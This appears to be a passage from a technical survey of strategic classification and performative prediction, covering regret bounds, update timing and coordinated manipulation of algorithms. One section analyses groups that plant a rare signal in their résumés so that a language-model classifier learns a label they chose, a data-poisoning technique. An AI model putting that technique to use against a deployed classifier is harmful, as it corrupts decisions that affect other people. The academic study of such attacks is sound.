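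$$\frac{RdC}{\delta}\sqrt{T}+3K\delta T.$$

Keeping the perturbed models inside the allowed set adds another term proportional to $\delta T$. A small $\delta$ makes the estimates noisy, and a large one means deploying models far from the current best guess. Choosing $\delta$ proportional to $T^{-1/4}$ balances these effects, and both terms grow as $T^{3/4}$. The average excess loss therefore falls only as $T^{-1/4}$, so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many with exact gradients.

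Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, apply this method to spam filtering when the learner cannot observe the spammers' original messages or costs, which can differ from one spammer to another. They assume that honest senders do not respond to the filter, so the learner can calculate an exact gradient for each honest message and use the random estimate only for spam. If a share $q$ of messages is spam, the main term of the regret bound is proportional to $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}q^{1/4}$. This term is half as large when one message in 16 is spam as when every message is. Without spam, the regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$.

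These guarantees assume that people respond fully before the decision-maker measures its loss. Finding the best commitment can be much harder when the other side is still learning. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which finding the best commitment takes exponentially many rounds against some learning opponents.

### When small steps lead to the best commitment

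Following the gradient is guaranteed to reach the best commitment only if deployed loss is convex, meaning it has no separate local minima. The university's deployed loss is convex for every $c$. The lender's error rate is $|t-0.7|$ for cutoffs $t$ between 0.2 and 1, which is also convex, even though its error rate on any fixed set of data is not. Below 0.2 everyone can pass, so the error rate stays at 50%. A lender who starts at 0.1 with perturbations of 0.05 would not learn which way to move the cutoff.

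Dong and colleagues prove that the deployed loss of their spam filter is convex under certain conditions. The filter must use a linear score with a logistic or hinge loss, and spammers must want the lowest possible spam score. The cost of altering a message must be convex, depend only on the change made, and grow faster than linearly with the size of that change, as a quadratic cost does. If the cost is proportional to the size of the change, spammers either leave their messages alone or gain without limit by changing them more, so they may have no best response.

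This result depends on the assumption that honest senders do not respond. With the university's quadratic cost and $c=1$, a person at $x$ who wants a high score ends up with a score of $\theta x+\theta^2$, which is convex in $\theta$. The loss stays convex if the person is unqualified, because it increases with the score. For a qualified person, the loss decreases with the score and may not be convex. At $x=0$, for example, a qualified person's hinge loss is $\max(0,\,1-\theta^2)$, which is not convex because it peaks at $\theta=0$.

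Miller and colleagues give conditions for deployed loss to be convex that do not depend on what agents want. One is mixture dominance: for any fixed model, the loss on data from deploying the average of two models is no higher than the average of its losses on data from deploying each. If this holds, deployed loss is convex whenever $\rho=\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is at most 0.5, half the threshold below which retraining is certain to converge. Above 0.5, deployed loss may be concave, as in their example where retraining found the worst model.

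The deployed loss can also be convex when responses are strong. Suppose a model predicts one number with squared error, and predicting $\theta$ gives outcomes with mean $3\theta$ and variance 1. The deployed loss is $4\theta^2+1$, which is smallest at $\theta=0$. Retraining triples the prediction every round, so it diverges, while small enough gradient steps on the deployed loss converge to 0.

Without convexity, all of these gradient methods can stop at a poor local minimum. Trying several starting points may help, but the hardness results for computing the equilibrium still apply. If a decision-maker cannot efficiently compute the best commitment even when it knows exactly how agents will respond, it cannot expect to find that commitment efficiently by experiment.

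### Estimating the response and plugging it in

The perturbation method is slow partly because it reduces everything people do to one number, the loss. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the decision-maker also sees the data each deployment produces. The decision-maker can use this data to estimate how people respond, and then choose a model as if the estimate were correct.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) do this gradually with performative gradient descent, introduced in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*. The method assumes that the data follow a known type of distribution whose parameters depend on the model in an unknown way, such as a normal distribution with a mean that shifts. The decision-maker begins with a few ordinary gradient steps on current data and estimates the mean after each. It then compares changes in the mean with changes in the model over recent deployments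 to estimate how the mean responds to the model. At each later step, it uses this estimate to approximate the term that ordinary gradient steps omit, and follows the full gradient.

For example, suppose the university deploys a weight of 0.8 and finds a mean result of 0.8, then deploys 0.7 and finds a mean of 0.7. It concludes that inflation rises by 1 per unit of weight. At 0.7, the direct term is 0.09 and the omitted term is 0.69. Subtracting 0.1 times their sum lowers the weight to about 0.62. Subtracting 0.1 times the direct term alone would lower it only to about 0.69.

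If each estimated mean can be wrong by $\sigma$, the slope estimated from two models a distance $s$ apart can be wrong by $2\sigma/s$. Small steps therefore magnify the noise, while large steps miss any curvature in the response. For one parameter and a convex deployed loss, Izzo and colleagues show that the method gets close to the best commitment but stops improving after roughly $\sigma^{-4/5}$ deployments, or about 40 for $\sigma=0.01$, ignoring constants.

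In a simulated spam filter, the method reduced deployed loss by about 9% compared with gradient steps on current data, while full retraining oscillated between two worse models. In a simulated regression, the reduction was more than tenfold. The simulated data had the form that the method assumes, so these results do not show how well it works when that assumption is wrong. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), by the same researchers, extends the method to populations that take time to adapt.

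Miller and colleagues first estimate how people respond, then optimise the model. They assume that deploying $\theta$ adds $M\theta$ to everyone's data, for some unknown matrix $M$, which holds for the university and for the credit-scoring simulator. The decision-maker first deploys many random models and estimates $M$ by ordinary linear regression. It then deploys a model with all weights zero, which nobody has a reason to game, to collect data without any response. Finally, it searches for the best model without further deployments, adding each candidate's estimated response to those data.

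The two-stage method takes on the order of $d/\Delta$ samples to get within $\Delta$ of the best deployed loss, compared with $d^2/\Delta^2$ for perturbation methods. With ten parameters and $\Delta=0.01$, that is 1,000 samples compared with a million, ignoring constants. In the credit-scoring simulation, when borrowers responded only weakly, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while the perturbation method had not fully converged after a million. When borrowers responded strongly, the perturbation method failed even after extensive tuning.

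This efficiency depends on assuming the right form of response. In the lender's example, applicants raise the average score by 0.02 at every cutoff from 0.2 to 1, because the same share of them always raise their scores by the same amounts. A lender that assumed a higher cutoff shifts all scores equally would estimate that shift as zero, conclude that its cutoff has no effect on scores, and choose 0.50. Its error rate would be 20%, twice the rate that retraining from 0.50 eventually reaches.

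A lender could find the best cutoff from a single deployment if it assumed that people move exactly to the cutoff, up to some maximum distance. With a cutoff of 0.50, the lender would see no one between 0.30 and 0.50 and infer that the maximum is 0.2. If it also learned that everyone at the cutoff is unqualified and everyone above it is qualified, it could work out that the best cutoff is 0.70.

### Learning from one applicant at a time

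Another approach assumes nothing about the distribution of people, who may arrive in the worst possible order. It does require the decision-maker to know the manipulation graph, which shows how each person can change their features. For each person, the decision-maker announces a classifier, the person changes their features if that gets them accepted, and the decision-maker then sees their final features and true label. The decision-maker tries to limit the total number of mistakes.

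Suppose some classifier in the class classifies everyone correctly after they respond to it. Let $k$ be the largest number of moves open to anyone, and let $D$ be the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner can be forced to make if nobody moves. Cohen and colleagues prove that a learner that sees people's original features before choosing a classifier can make at most on the order of $D\log k$ mistakes. If it sees only people's features after they move, the best bound for deterministic learners is about $Dk$, which is exponentially worse in $k$.

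Hiding people's original features from the learner can greatly increase the number of mistakes it makes, as the following example shows. A hub is linked to $k$ outer points, and people can move along any link. Each classifier in the class accepts one outer point and nothing else, and one of these classifiers is right about everyone, so only people at the hub or the correct outer point are qualified. If the learner accepts a wrong outer point, an unqualified person there causes a mistake that rules out only that point. If it rejects everything, a qualified person at the hub causes a mistake that reveals nothing. If it accepts the hub, unqualified people move there, and the learner can't tell which outer point they came from. An adversary can therefore cause $k-1$ mistakes, even though $D$ is only 1. A learner that saw people's original features first would make at most one mistake.

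Randomising helps in this example because if the learner picks one of the outer points at random, an adversary who chose an unqualified person beforehand causes a mistake with probability only $1/k$. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) show how far this advantage extends in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*. With $n$ classifiers and $T$ people, their simplest algorithm keeps a list of the classifiers it has not ruled out. With probability $p=\sqrt{\log n/T}$ it accepts the next person whatever their features, and otherwise it uses a random classifier from the list. Someone who is sure of acceptance has no reason to change their features, so the learner sees the original ones and can remove every classifier that would have been wrong about that person.

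If a share $s$ of the listed classifiers would be wrong about the next person, a random one makes a mistake with probability $s$, while accepting everyone would remove that share from the list. The situations that cause the most mistakes are therefore also the ones in which exploring teaches the learner most. The expected number of mistakes is at most

$$pT+\frac{1-p}{p}\log n,$$

which is less than $2\sqrt{T\log n}$. With 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 people, the bound is about 520 mistakes. Trying each classifier until it fails could take 999.

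This advantage disappears over long periods. Hutton and colleagues prove that after about $Dk^2$ people, even a randomised algorithm cannot guarantee fewer than order $Dk$ mistakes. In their construction, an unqualified person can reach the point accepted by every classifier except classifier $i$, where $i$ is hidden from the learner. If the learner chooses a classifier from the class, each wrong guess rules out only one. A learner could expose the person's position by accepting everyone, but the adversary sees the learner's probabilities and sends people for whom such attempts lead to mistakes.

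If no classifier is right about everyone, the learner can still aim for low Stackelberg regret. An earlier algorithm had regret of about $T^{3/4}$ because it learned only from rounds in which it accepted everyone. Hutton and colleagues reduce this to the order of $\sqrt{T\log n}$, the best possible rate even when nobody games. Their algorithm also learns from rejections, since a rejected person had no reason to move and so shows their original features. The learner must reveal the classifier it draws each round, because otherwise its regret may grow in proportion to $T$. It must also be able to accept everyone, even if that rule is outside its class. Without that option, regret grows with the number of classifiers in some cases.

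Lenders may not be able to use this improvement, because they rarely learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. They can still use the slower algorithm, which learns only from accepted applicants.

A learner who does not know the manipulation graph needs other information. If the graph is one of $N$ candidates and the learner sees features both before and after each move, Cohen and colleagues bound the number of mistakes by about $Dk\log k+\log N$. A long list of candidates adds little to this bound, but the list must include the correct graph.

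### The regret a designer chooses

The regret that no-regret learners keep low is external regret, which takes the data that people actually produced as given. If $\mu_t$ is the response to the model $\theta_t$, the two kinds of regret are

$$\text{external: }\;\sum_t L(\mu_t,\theta_t)-\min_\theta\sum_t L(\mu_t,\theta),$$

$$\text{Stackelberg: }\;\sum_t L(\mu_t,\theta_t)-\min_\theta\sum_t L(\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta),\theta).$$

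*Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) proves that a learner sometimes cannot keep both low. Its example has two classifiers and four types of person, who can each move by up to 0.1.

| Type | Features | Qualified | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, 0.5) | No | 5% |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.6) | No | 15% |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.9) | Yes | 5% |
| 4 | (0.65, 0.3) | Yes | 75% |

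Classifier A accepts people if $x_1+x_2\geq1$, and classifier B accepts them if $0.5x_1-x_2+0.25\geq0$. The error rates depend on which one people are responding to.

| Deployed classifier | Errors of A on the resulting data | Errors of B on the resulting data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5% |
| B | 90% | 25% |

The best commitment is A, with 20% errors compared with 25% for B. But B looks much better on data collected under A, because the unqualified people have not adjusted their features to pass B. A looks very inaccurate on data collected under B, because type 4 people start just below A's cutoff. They would move to pass A, but B already accepts them where they are, so they stay there and A appears to reject them.

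If the learner deploys A for a share $q$ of rounds, its external regret is $0.15q$ per round and its Stackelberg regret is $0.05(1-q)$. The learner must therefore deploy B in almost every round to bring external regret to zero, but A to bring Stackelberg regret to zero. Retraining would also switch from A to B and stay there. A designer who picks an algorithm for its low-regret guarantee is thus also choosing between A and B, and the usual definition, external regret, leads to B, the worse outcome here.

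The two aims are sometimes compatible. A lender who keeps its cutoff at 0.70 has no regret of either kind, because that cutoff is both stable and the best commitment. At 0.60 it has no external regret, but its Stackelberg regret is 10% of decisions. The university cannot avoid both kinds of regret at once. Its stable weight has a Stackelberg regret of about 0.028 per round, and its best commitment has an external regret of about 0.031.

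Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm, Grinder, that minimises Stackelberg regret for linear classifiers. If people can move by at most $r$, someone seen at one point could have appeared anywhere within $2r$ of it under another classifier. The learner therefore knows how any classifier whose boundary is more than $2r$ from that point would have classified them, so one observation can evaluate many classifiers. The regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, with a factor that depends on how finely the observations divide up the set of classifiers. Hutton and colleagues point out that the bound can grow in proportion to $T$ for some sequences of people. Grinder also has to calculate high-dimensional volumes, which is computationally hard, so Chen and colleagues present it mainly as a result about how much information the learner needs. In simulations with two features and 1,000 rounds, it beat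 a standard algorithm but did worse as people could move further.

### What experiments cost applicants

All these methods sometimes use a classifier that the decision-maker has reason to think is not the best, and this harms some of the people being classified. Suppose the lender has reached a cutoff of 0.70 but keeps testing 0.65 and 0.75. Each test cutoff misclassifies 5% of applicants. At 0.75, these are qualified applicants who started between 0.50 and 0.55 and can no longer reach the cutoff. They would have got a loan at 0.70.

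Testing smaller changes to the cutoff harms fewer people per round but requires more applicants. If the current cutoff is 0.60, comparing 0.55 with 0.65 means distinguishing error rates of 15% and 5%. About 70 applicants at each cutoff are enough to make the expected difference twice its standard error. Comparing 0.59 with 0.61 means distinguishing 11% from 9%, which takes about 1,800 applicants at each cutoff by the same standard.

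The first stage of the two-stage method can be particularly harsh. Miller and colleagues draw each weight in this stage from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so a university using it would give the test a negative weight half the time, rewarding students for doing badly. With $c=1$, its average loss would be 5, compared with 0.289 at the best commitment. The method also works with other distributions. The university could vary its weight around 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which would raise the average loss by only 0.03, but it would then need 100 times as many students to estimate their response equally well.

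Izzo and colleagues avoid separate experiments by learning from successive updates to the model, but this can take a long time because their method needs at least as many past updates as the model has parameters. A bank that updated a ten-parameter model every three months would need two and a half years to collect them. Izzo and colleagues consider the requirement practical because many systems update every few days. Comparing models over time also risks confusing people's response to the model with the effects of other changes. If the university lowers its weight in the same year that the test gets harder, results fall for both reasons, but the method attributes the whole fall to the weight. Randomly assigning students to different weights in the same year would avoid this, but it would treat equally good students differently.

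Accepting everyone at random moments avoids harming qualified applicants, but the lender bears the cost of learning instead. In the example with 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 people, Hutton and colleagues' algorithm would accept about 263 people regardless of their features. If half of them were unqualified, the lender would make about 130 bad loans. Accepting people this way also lets the lender learn whether those it would normally reject repay.

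## Choosing how often to update

Most guarantees for learning the best commitment assume that people have finished responding before the decision-maker measures its loss, but in practice people take time to adapt. Zrnic and colleagues model both sides as learning. Agents revise their features at their own pace, and the decision-maker chooses whether to update more slowly than they do (proactive) or faster (reactive). The main result is that the slower player becomes the leader.

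### Why the slower player leads

Suppose a company keeps the same spam filter for many months, while spammers revise their emails every week. Spammers' clicks during that time depend on this filter, so they do best by writing emails that pass it. The company can predict this and choose its filter accordingly, which makes it the Stackelberg leader.

Now suppose the company retrains the filter every couple of hours. The filter may block Monday morning's successful wording by lunchtime, so a spammer's clicks for the week depend almost entirely on how the filter reacts. The best wording is therefore the one that does well after the filter has retrained. The spammers now lead, although the company has more data and computing power.

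In the formal model, an epoch is the period between two updates of the slower player. It starts with one update by the slower player, followed by $\tau$ updates by the faster one. Zrnic and colleagues don't assume that agents use any particular algorithm, only that they are no-regret learners in a sense that depends on who is faster. If the decision-maker is proactive, then within each epoch

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(\mu_{t,1},\theta_t)+\dots+R(\mu_{t,\tau},\theta_t)}{\tau}\right]\longrightarrow\min_\mu R(\mu,\theta_t)\quad\text{as }\tau\to\infty,$$

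where $\mu_{t,j}$ is the agents' $j$th action in epoch $t$. If the decision-maker is reactive and answers $\mu$ with the model $\theta_R(\mu)$, then over many epochs

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(\mu_1,\theta_R(\mu_1))+\dots+R(\mu_T,\theta_R(\mu_T))}{T}\right]\longrightarrow\min_\mu R(\mu,\theta_R(\mu))\quad\text{as }T\to\infty.$$

The first condition is mild because agents face a fixed model, and gradient descent satisfies it if their loss is convex. The second condition requires the agents themselves to have low Stackelberg regret. They must do as well as they would have with the best fixed action, taking into account how the model would have changed in response to that action. Agents who only keep their external regret low may not meet this condition, because external regret takes each model as given.

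The slower player therefore leads only if it judges each action by the results after the faster player has responded. Updating slowly is not enough, since a decision-maker who retrains also waits for people to respond but ends at a stable model.

### When the decision-maker is slower

Zrnic and colleagues give the proactive decision-maker the random-perturbation method of Flaxman and colleagues. In epoch $t$ it deploys $\theta_t=\phi_t+\delta u_t$, a random perturbation of its current best guess $\phi_t$, and then updates the guess to

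$$\phi_{t+1}=\Pi\Big(\phi_t-\eta_t\,\frac d\delta\,L(\bar\mu_t,\theta_t)\,u_t\Big).$$

Here $\bar\mu_t$ is the agents' average action during the epoch, $\eta_t$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest allowed model. The only change from the original method is that $\bar\mu_t$ replaces a perfect best response.

Let $F(\theta)=L(\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta),\theta)$ be the deployed loss and $\theta^*$ the best commitment. If $F$ is convex, the losses are bounded and they change smoothly enough, the theorem bounds the decision-maker's regret by

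$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mathbb{E}F(\theta_t)-F(\theta^*)\big)\le C\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}+\beta_\mu D\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar\mu_t-\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta_t)\|.$$

The first term is the usual one for the perturbation method, with a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on $T$ or $d$. The second arises because the agents respond imperfectly. In it, $\beta_\mu$ limits how fast the loss changes with $\mu$, and $D$ is the largest distance between two allowed models. As $\tau$ grows, the agents' average action approaches their best response and the second term vanishes. If $F$ is not convex, the method still reaches a local optimum of a smoothed version of $F$, provided the agents' actions converge to their best responses.

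A decision-maker cannot wait forever between updates, so a second theorem asks how long an epoch has to be. It supposes that agents follow gradient descent with step size $\eta_\mu$ and continue each epoch from where they ended the last. Their loss must satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition,

$$\gamma\big(R(\mu,\theta)-\min_{\mu'}R(\mu',\theta)\big)\le\tfrac12\|\nabla_\mu R(\mu,\theta)\|^2,$$

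which says that the loss is steep wherever it is well above its minimum. It allows some non-convex losses but rules out poor local minima. Let $K$ be the condition number, the smoothness of the agents' loss divided by $\gamma$. According to the theorem, a constant epoch length is enough to keep the regret at the order of $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$ if

$$\tau>\frac{\log K}{\log\big(1/(1-\gamma\eta_\mu)\big)}.$$

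For $K=10$ and $\gamma\eta_\mu=0.05$, this is $2.303/0.0513=44.9$, so the agents need 45 updates for each update of the model. If they revise their features weekly, the decision-maker can change its model at most about once every ten months. The bound also contains a factor that falls from about 360 at 45 updates to 1.5 at 90, so a cautious decision-maker would wait longer than the minimum.

The constant-length result is too strong as stated, because the proof leaves out two effects. First, the update multiplies every measured loss by $d/\delta$, which magnifies any error in the agents' response by the same factor. Second, the random direction changes between epochs, so the deployed model changes by more than the gradient step. Agents therefore have to keep adjusting to a new perturbation, however small the steps in $\phi$ become.

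The university shows the effect. With $c=1$, the condition number of the students' problem is 1, so the formula accepts even a single student update per epoch. Suppose each update closes 5% of the gap between the students' current inflation and their best response, and let $\kappa$ be the share of the gap that remains at the end of an epoch. A small change in the weight then produces only $1-\kappa$ of its full effect on inflation before the university measures its loss. The method settles where

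$$1-\theta=(2-\kappa)\,\theta^3.$$

| Student updates per epoch | Share of the gap left | Weight reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.676 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.637 |
| 45 | 10% | 0.597 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.590 |

A university that updates too soon ends somewhere between the best commitment, 0.590, and the stable weight, 0.682, however many epochs it runs. In this example, epochs that grow with the logarithm of $T$ are long enough to restore the $T^{3/4}$ rate, because the remaining gap shrinks exponentially with the length of the epoch.

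Zrnic and colleagues also note that if agents started afresh each epoch instead of continuing from where they stopped in the previous one, a constant epoch length would add regret in proportion to $T$. This is a concern for a university, because its applicants are different people every year. They start from where the last applicants stopped only if teachers, tutors or online forums pass on what worked.

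### When the decision-maker is faster

A reactive decision-maker needs no special method. It can run ordinary gradient descent on current data, or any other procedure that converges to its best response while the agents stand still. Let

$$\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu)=\arg\min_\theta L(\mu,\theta),\qquad G(\mu)=R(\mu,\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu)),$$

so that $G$ is the agents' loss once the decision-maker has caught up with them. The agents' equilibrium is the $\mu$ that minimises $G$, together with the decision-maker's response.

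Zrnic and colleagues first prove that, as $\tau$ grows, the agents' total loss over any fixed number of epochs approaches the sum of $G(\mu_t)$. This follows from continuity, because the model at the end of each epoch approaches $\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu_t)$. The result holds even if the agents choose their actions badly, so a fast enough decision-maker puts them in the leader's position regardless of how well they play.

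For the reactive case, the theorem also assumes the agents' no-regret condition, and the average losses of both sides then converge to their values at the agents' equilibrium. The proof compares the real sequence of actions with an imaginary one in which the decision-maker responds perfectly. Both start from the same $\mu_1$. If the first few actions in the two sequences are close, the decision-maker's models are close too. The agents' next actions are then also close, provided they depend continuously on the history. By induction, the sequences stay close when $\tau$ is large. In the imaginary sequence, the no-regret condition implies that the average of $G(\mu_t)$ converges to the minimum of $G$. Since $G$ attains its minimum at a unique point and the set of possible actions is closed and bounded, the agents must spend almost all their time near that point, so the decision-maker's average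 loss converges as well.

Unlike the proactive result, this one gives no rate. It takes $\tau$ to infinity before $T$, so the epoch length needed may grow with the number of epochs. It also excludes agents who act on a trigger, because their actions jump. Finally, it requires the decision-maker to have a unique best response, but the lender often has many cutoffs that are equally good on current data.

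The university satisfies the uniqueness condition. When students inflate their results by $\mu$, it responds with a weight of $1/(1+\mu^2)$. Students who act together and expect this choose $\mu$ to minimise

$$\frac{c}{2}\mu^2-\frac{\mu}{1+\mu^2}.$$

For $c=1$, the minimum is where $\mu(1+\mu^2)^2=1-\mu^2$, which gives $\mu=0.492$ and a weight of 0.805.

| | Inflation | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The university leads | 0.590 | 0.590 |
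| Neither anticipates the other | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| The students lead | 0.492 | 0.805 |

Students inflate least when they lead, because they know that the university will trust the test more if they hold back.

Zrnic and colleagues simulated both orders of play with a logistic regression classifier and 100 data points. The slower player updated using random perturbations, and the faster one used gradient descent. Average losses approached those at the predicted equilibria. The runs lasted 50,000 epochs, each with one update by the slower player and 100 or 200 by the faster one. At one slow update a day, a run would take 137 years, so the simulations confirm the predicted outcomes without showing that anyone would reach them in practice.

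### Whether separate people can lead

In the simulations, a single algorithm chose $\mu$ for all agents. Real students each choose their own inflation, and one student hardly affects the data that the university learns from. With $N$ students and $c=1$, an average student who knew exactly how the university would react would inflate only about $0.43/N$ less than one who took the weight as given, or about 0.0004 less in a class of 1,000. A student who inflates less takes the whole loss, while all students share the benefit of the higher weight.

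Separate students therefore treat the weight as fixed and inflate by $\theta/c$. If the university always catches up before they act again, their inflation goes from $\mu$ to

$$\frac{1}{c\,(1+\mu^2)},$$

which is the retraining process seen from the students' side. With $c=1$ it ends at the stable weight of 0.682. With $c=0.25$, students who jump straight to their best response send the weight back and forth between 0.067 and 0.933, as retraining did. A united student body would hold it at 0.644.

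An agreement among students would be hard to keep. If everyone else inflates by 0.492 and the weight is 0.805, a single student does best to inflate by 0.805. Partial agreements achieve little. If a tenth of the students join a group that anticipates both the university's reaction and what the other students will do, the weight rises from 0.682 to only 0.683. If half join, it rises to 0.705, and students outside the group gain on average about twice as much as its members.

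Students also want different weights, because a higher weight helps those with good true results and hurts those with poor ones. If results are normally distributed, about 37% of students would be better off at the stable weight than at the agents' equilibrium. The theorem for reactive decision-makers therefore depends as much on organisation among the agents as on speed.

### Drivers who log off together

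Ride-hailing drivers come closest to meeting these conditions. Uber and Lyft add a surcharge to fares when drivers are scarce, and their pricing algorithms react within minutes. The University of Warwick reported in a 2017 statement that drivers were organising to switch off the app together and raise these surcharges. The statement described research by Möhlmann, Zalmanson and Henfridsson, who interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 entries on an online drivers' forum. Zrnic and colleagues use the practice as their example of agents who move first.

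WJLA's *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges* describes how 120 to 150 drivers raised fares at an airport near Washington. They waited in one car park and, several times a night, turned off their apps for a minute or two, then turned them on again when the fare was high enough. Youn (2019), in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, reported that they switched off about five minutes before a plane landed.

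A game between two drivers helps explain why the drivers could keep such an agreement when students probably could not. Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020) analyse this game in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*. The two drivers compete for an average of $D$ customers, with $D$ between 1 and 2. If $S$ drivers are online and $S<D$, the fare is the base fare plus a share $(D-S)/D$ of the maximum surcharge. A driver who goes offline alone gets only the customers the other driver leaves, an average of $D-1$, but at the higher fare. If both go offline, they return together and split the customers at the maximum fare. The table gives each driver's expected earnings for a base fare of $10 and a maximum surcharge of $8.

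| Customers | Both online | Online while the other is off | Offline while the other is on | Both offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $11.33 | $2.27 | $10.80 |
| 1.5 | $7.50 | $12.67 | $6.33 | $13.50 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $13.56 | $10.84 | $16.20 |

With 1.2 customers, the drivers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain from going offline together, but each does better by staying online whatever the other does. The students are in the same position. With 1.5 customers, going offline is best if the other driver does it too, so the drivers only need confidence in each other, which a shared car park can provide. With 1.8, going offline is best whatever the other driver does, so they don't need an agreement. Schröder and colleagues find that going offline becomes less attractive as customers become more sensitive to price.

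They also collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in mid-2019. At the Washington airport, evening surcharges rose and fell repeatedly with no apparent link to the number of seats on arriving planes. Routes in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, New York and Chennai had similar price patterns. The researchers think artificial shortages are the likely cause there as well, but they cannot prove it from prices alone because they had no data on which drivers were online.

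The log-offs show that people can anticipate an algorithm's reaction and exploit it together, but are weaker evidence that play settles at the agents' equilibrium. In the model of Schröder and colleagues, drivers profit because they can accept a customer at the high fare before the algorithm reacts to their return. If the algorithm reacted instantly, the fare would fall as soon as they returned, and they could keep it high only by keeping some drivers offline.

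Drivers at Boston's airport tried something closer to this in 2016. *Uber Surge Club*, an online case file, summarises an account from H. C. Robinson's 2017 dissertation. The drivers planned a 12-hour action and hired someone to ensure that only two of them were online at any time. Because working at the airport required a licence, the same people met there regularly, and one organiser estimated that they had contacted 20 leaders of informal driver groups. The surcharge rose at first, then stopped rising. The drivers suspected that Uber was showing fake cars in its app, and they gave up the tactic after the company threatened to deactivate their accounts.

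### Small groups that steer a classifier

The student group needed most of the class to join before it had much effect, but some collectives can succeed with far fewer people. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies a group that makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population. Its members agree on how to change their data before a firm trains a classifier on everyone's data. The paper describes this as a reversal of strategic classification, because the group anticipates what the firm will learn.

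One of their strategies is to plant a signal. Every member adds the same inconspicuous feature to their data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and pairs it with a label that the group wants the classifier to associate with it. Let $\xi$ be the share of ordinary people whose data already contain the signal. If the firm trains the best possible classifier, the signal produces the desired label for a share of people of at least

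$$1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi.$$

To see why, take any set of features $x$ that includes the signal. Let $q(x)$ be the share of people whose features would become $x$ if they added the signal, and $p(x)$ the share who already have those features. The group contributes $\alpha q(x)$ examples with the desired label, and at most $(1-\alpha)p(x)$ ordinary examples have a different label. The classifier can therefore predict a different label only where $q(x)\le p(x)(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. Summing over every $x$ with the signal gives the bound. If one ordinary person in 10,000 has the signal, a group making up 0.1% of the population succeeds at least 90% of the time.

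The freelancers are trying to change what the classifier learns from a rare signal, so they have almost no other data to outweigh. The students are trying to change the weight on a test, which depends on how much everyone inflates their scores. Freelancers also lose nothing by adding an extra character, while students who hold back give up part of their score.

Experiments on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform support the theory. The classifier, a language model, assigned IT skills to each résumé. A group needed to alter fewer than 100 résumés for almost perfect success when its members could change both the text and the label, and a few hundred when they could change only the text. Groups needed fewer members against better-trained models. A firm that fits its data more closely follows the group more reliably, so it is easier to lead.

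A group also has to know how the firm will react. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) describes how members can pool their data to estimate which strategy will work and how well. How good these estimates are depends on the number of members as well as their share of the population, so the same percentage of users has more power on a larger platform. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies how large a group needs to be when the firm trains with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model.

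Real groups are seldom united. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) gives the first theory of several groups acting on one classifier. Their success depends on their sizes and on how closely their aims agree. If two groups attach different labels to the same signal, each adds the contradicting examples that the other was trying to avoid. *Sync or Sink* (2025) derives bounds for groups whose members coordinate imperfectly, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) provides bounds that a group can calculate while knowing only part of what the others are doing. This research replaces the single $\mu$ of Zrnic and colleagues with groups of limited size and knowledge. It is mostly about what a group can achieve in one round of training, though, and leaves open whether many rounds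 of learning on both sides would lead to an equilibrium.

### Learning rates in place of waiting

Two learners can update equally often and still move at different speeds if one takes smaller steps. In two-timescale gradient methods, the leader's step size $a_k$ and the follower's step size $b_k$ both shrink over time, and the ratio $a_k/b_k$ approaches zero. The leader then almost stands still relative to the follower, so a small ratio has the same effect as a long epoch. For example, if $a_k=1/k$ and $b_k=1/k^{0.6}$, the ratio is 0.01 after 100,000 steps.

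*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (Martinez, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this inside a program that learns from rewards. One network turns observations into features, and another uses the features to estimate the value of each action. The value network is the leader, and it takes smaller steps so that the feature network, the follower, can adapt to it. The leader's full gradient would include the effect of its choices on the follower, but the method leaves that effect out because calculating it takes a lot of computation. Martinez and colleagues prove convergence to a first-order stationary point of the game, which is a weaker result than convergence to the Stackelberg equilibrium.

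The university would lose its lead if it took that shortcut. It would stop at the stable weight of 0.682 no matter how small its steps were, because the shortcut leaves out the same effect that retraining does.

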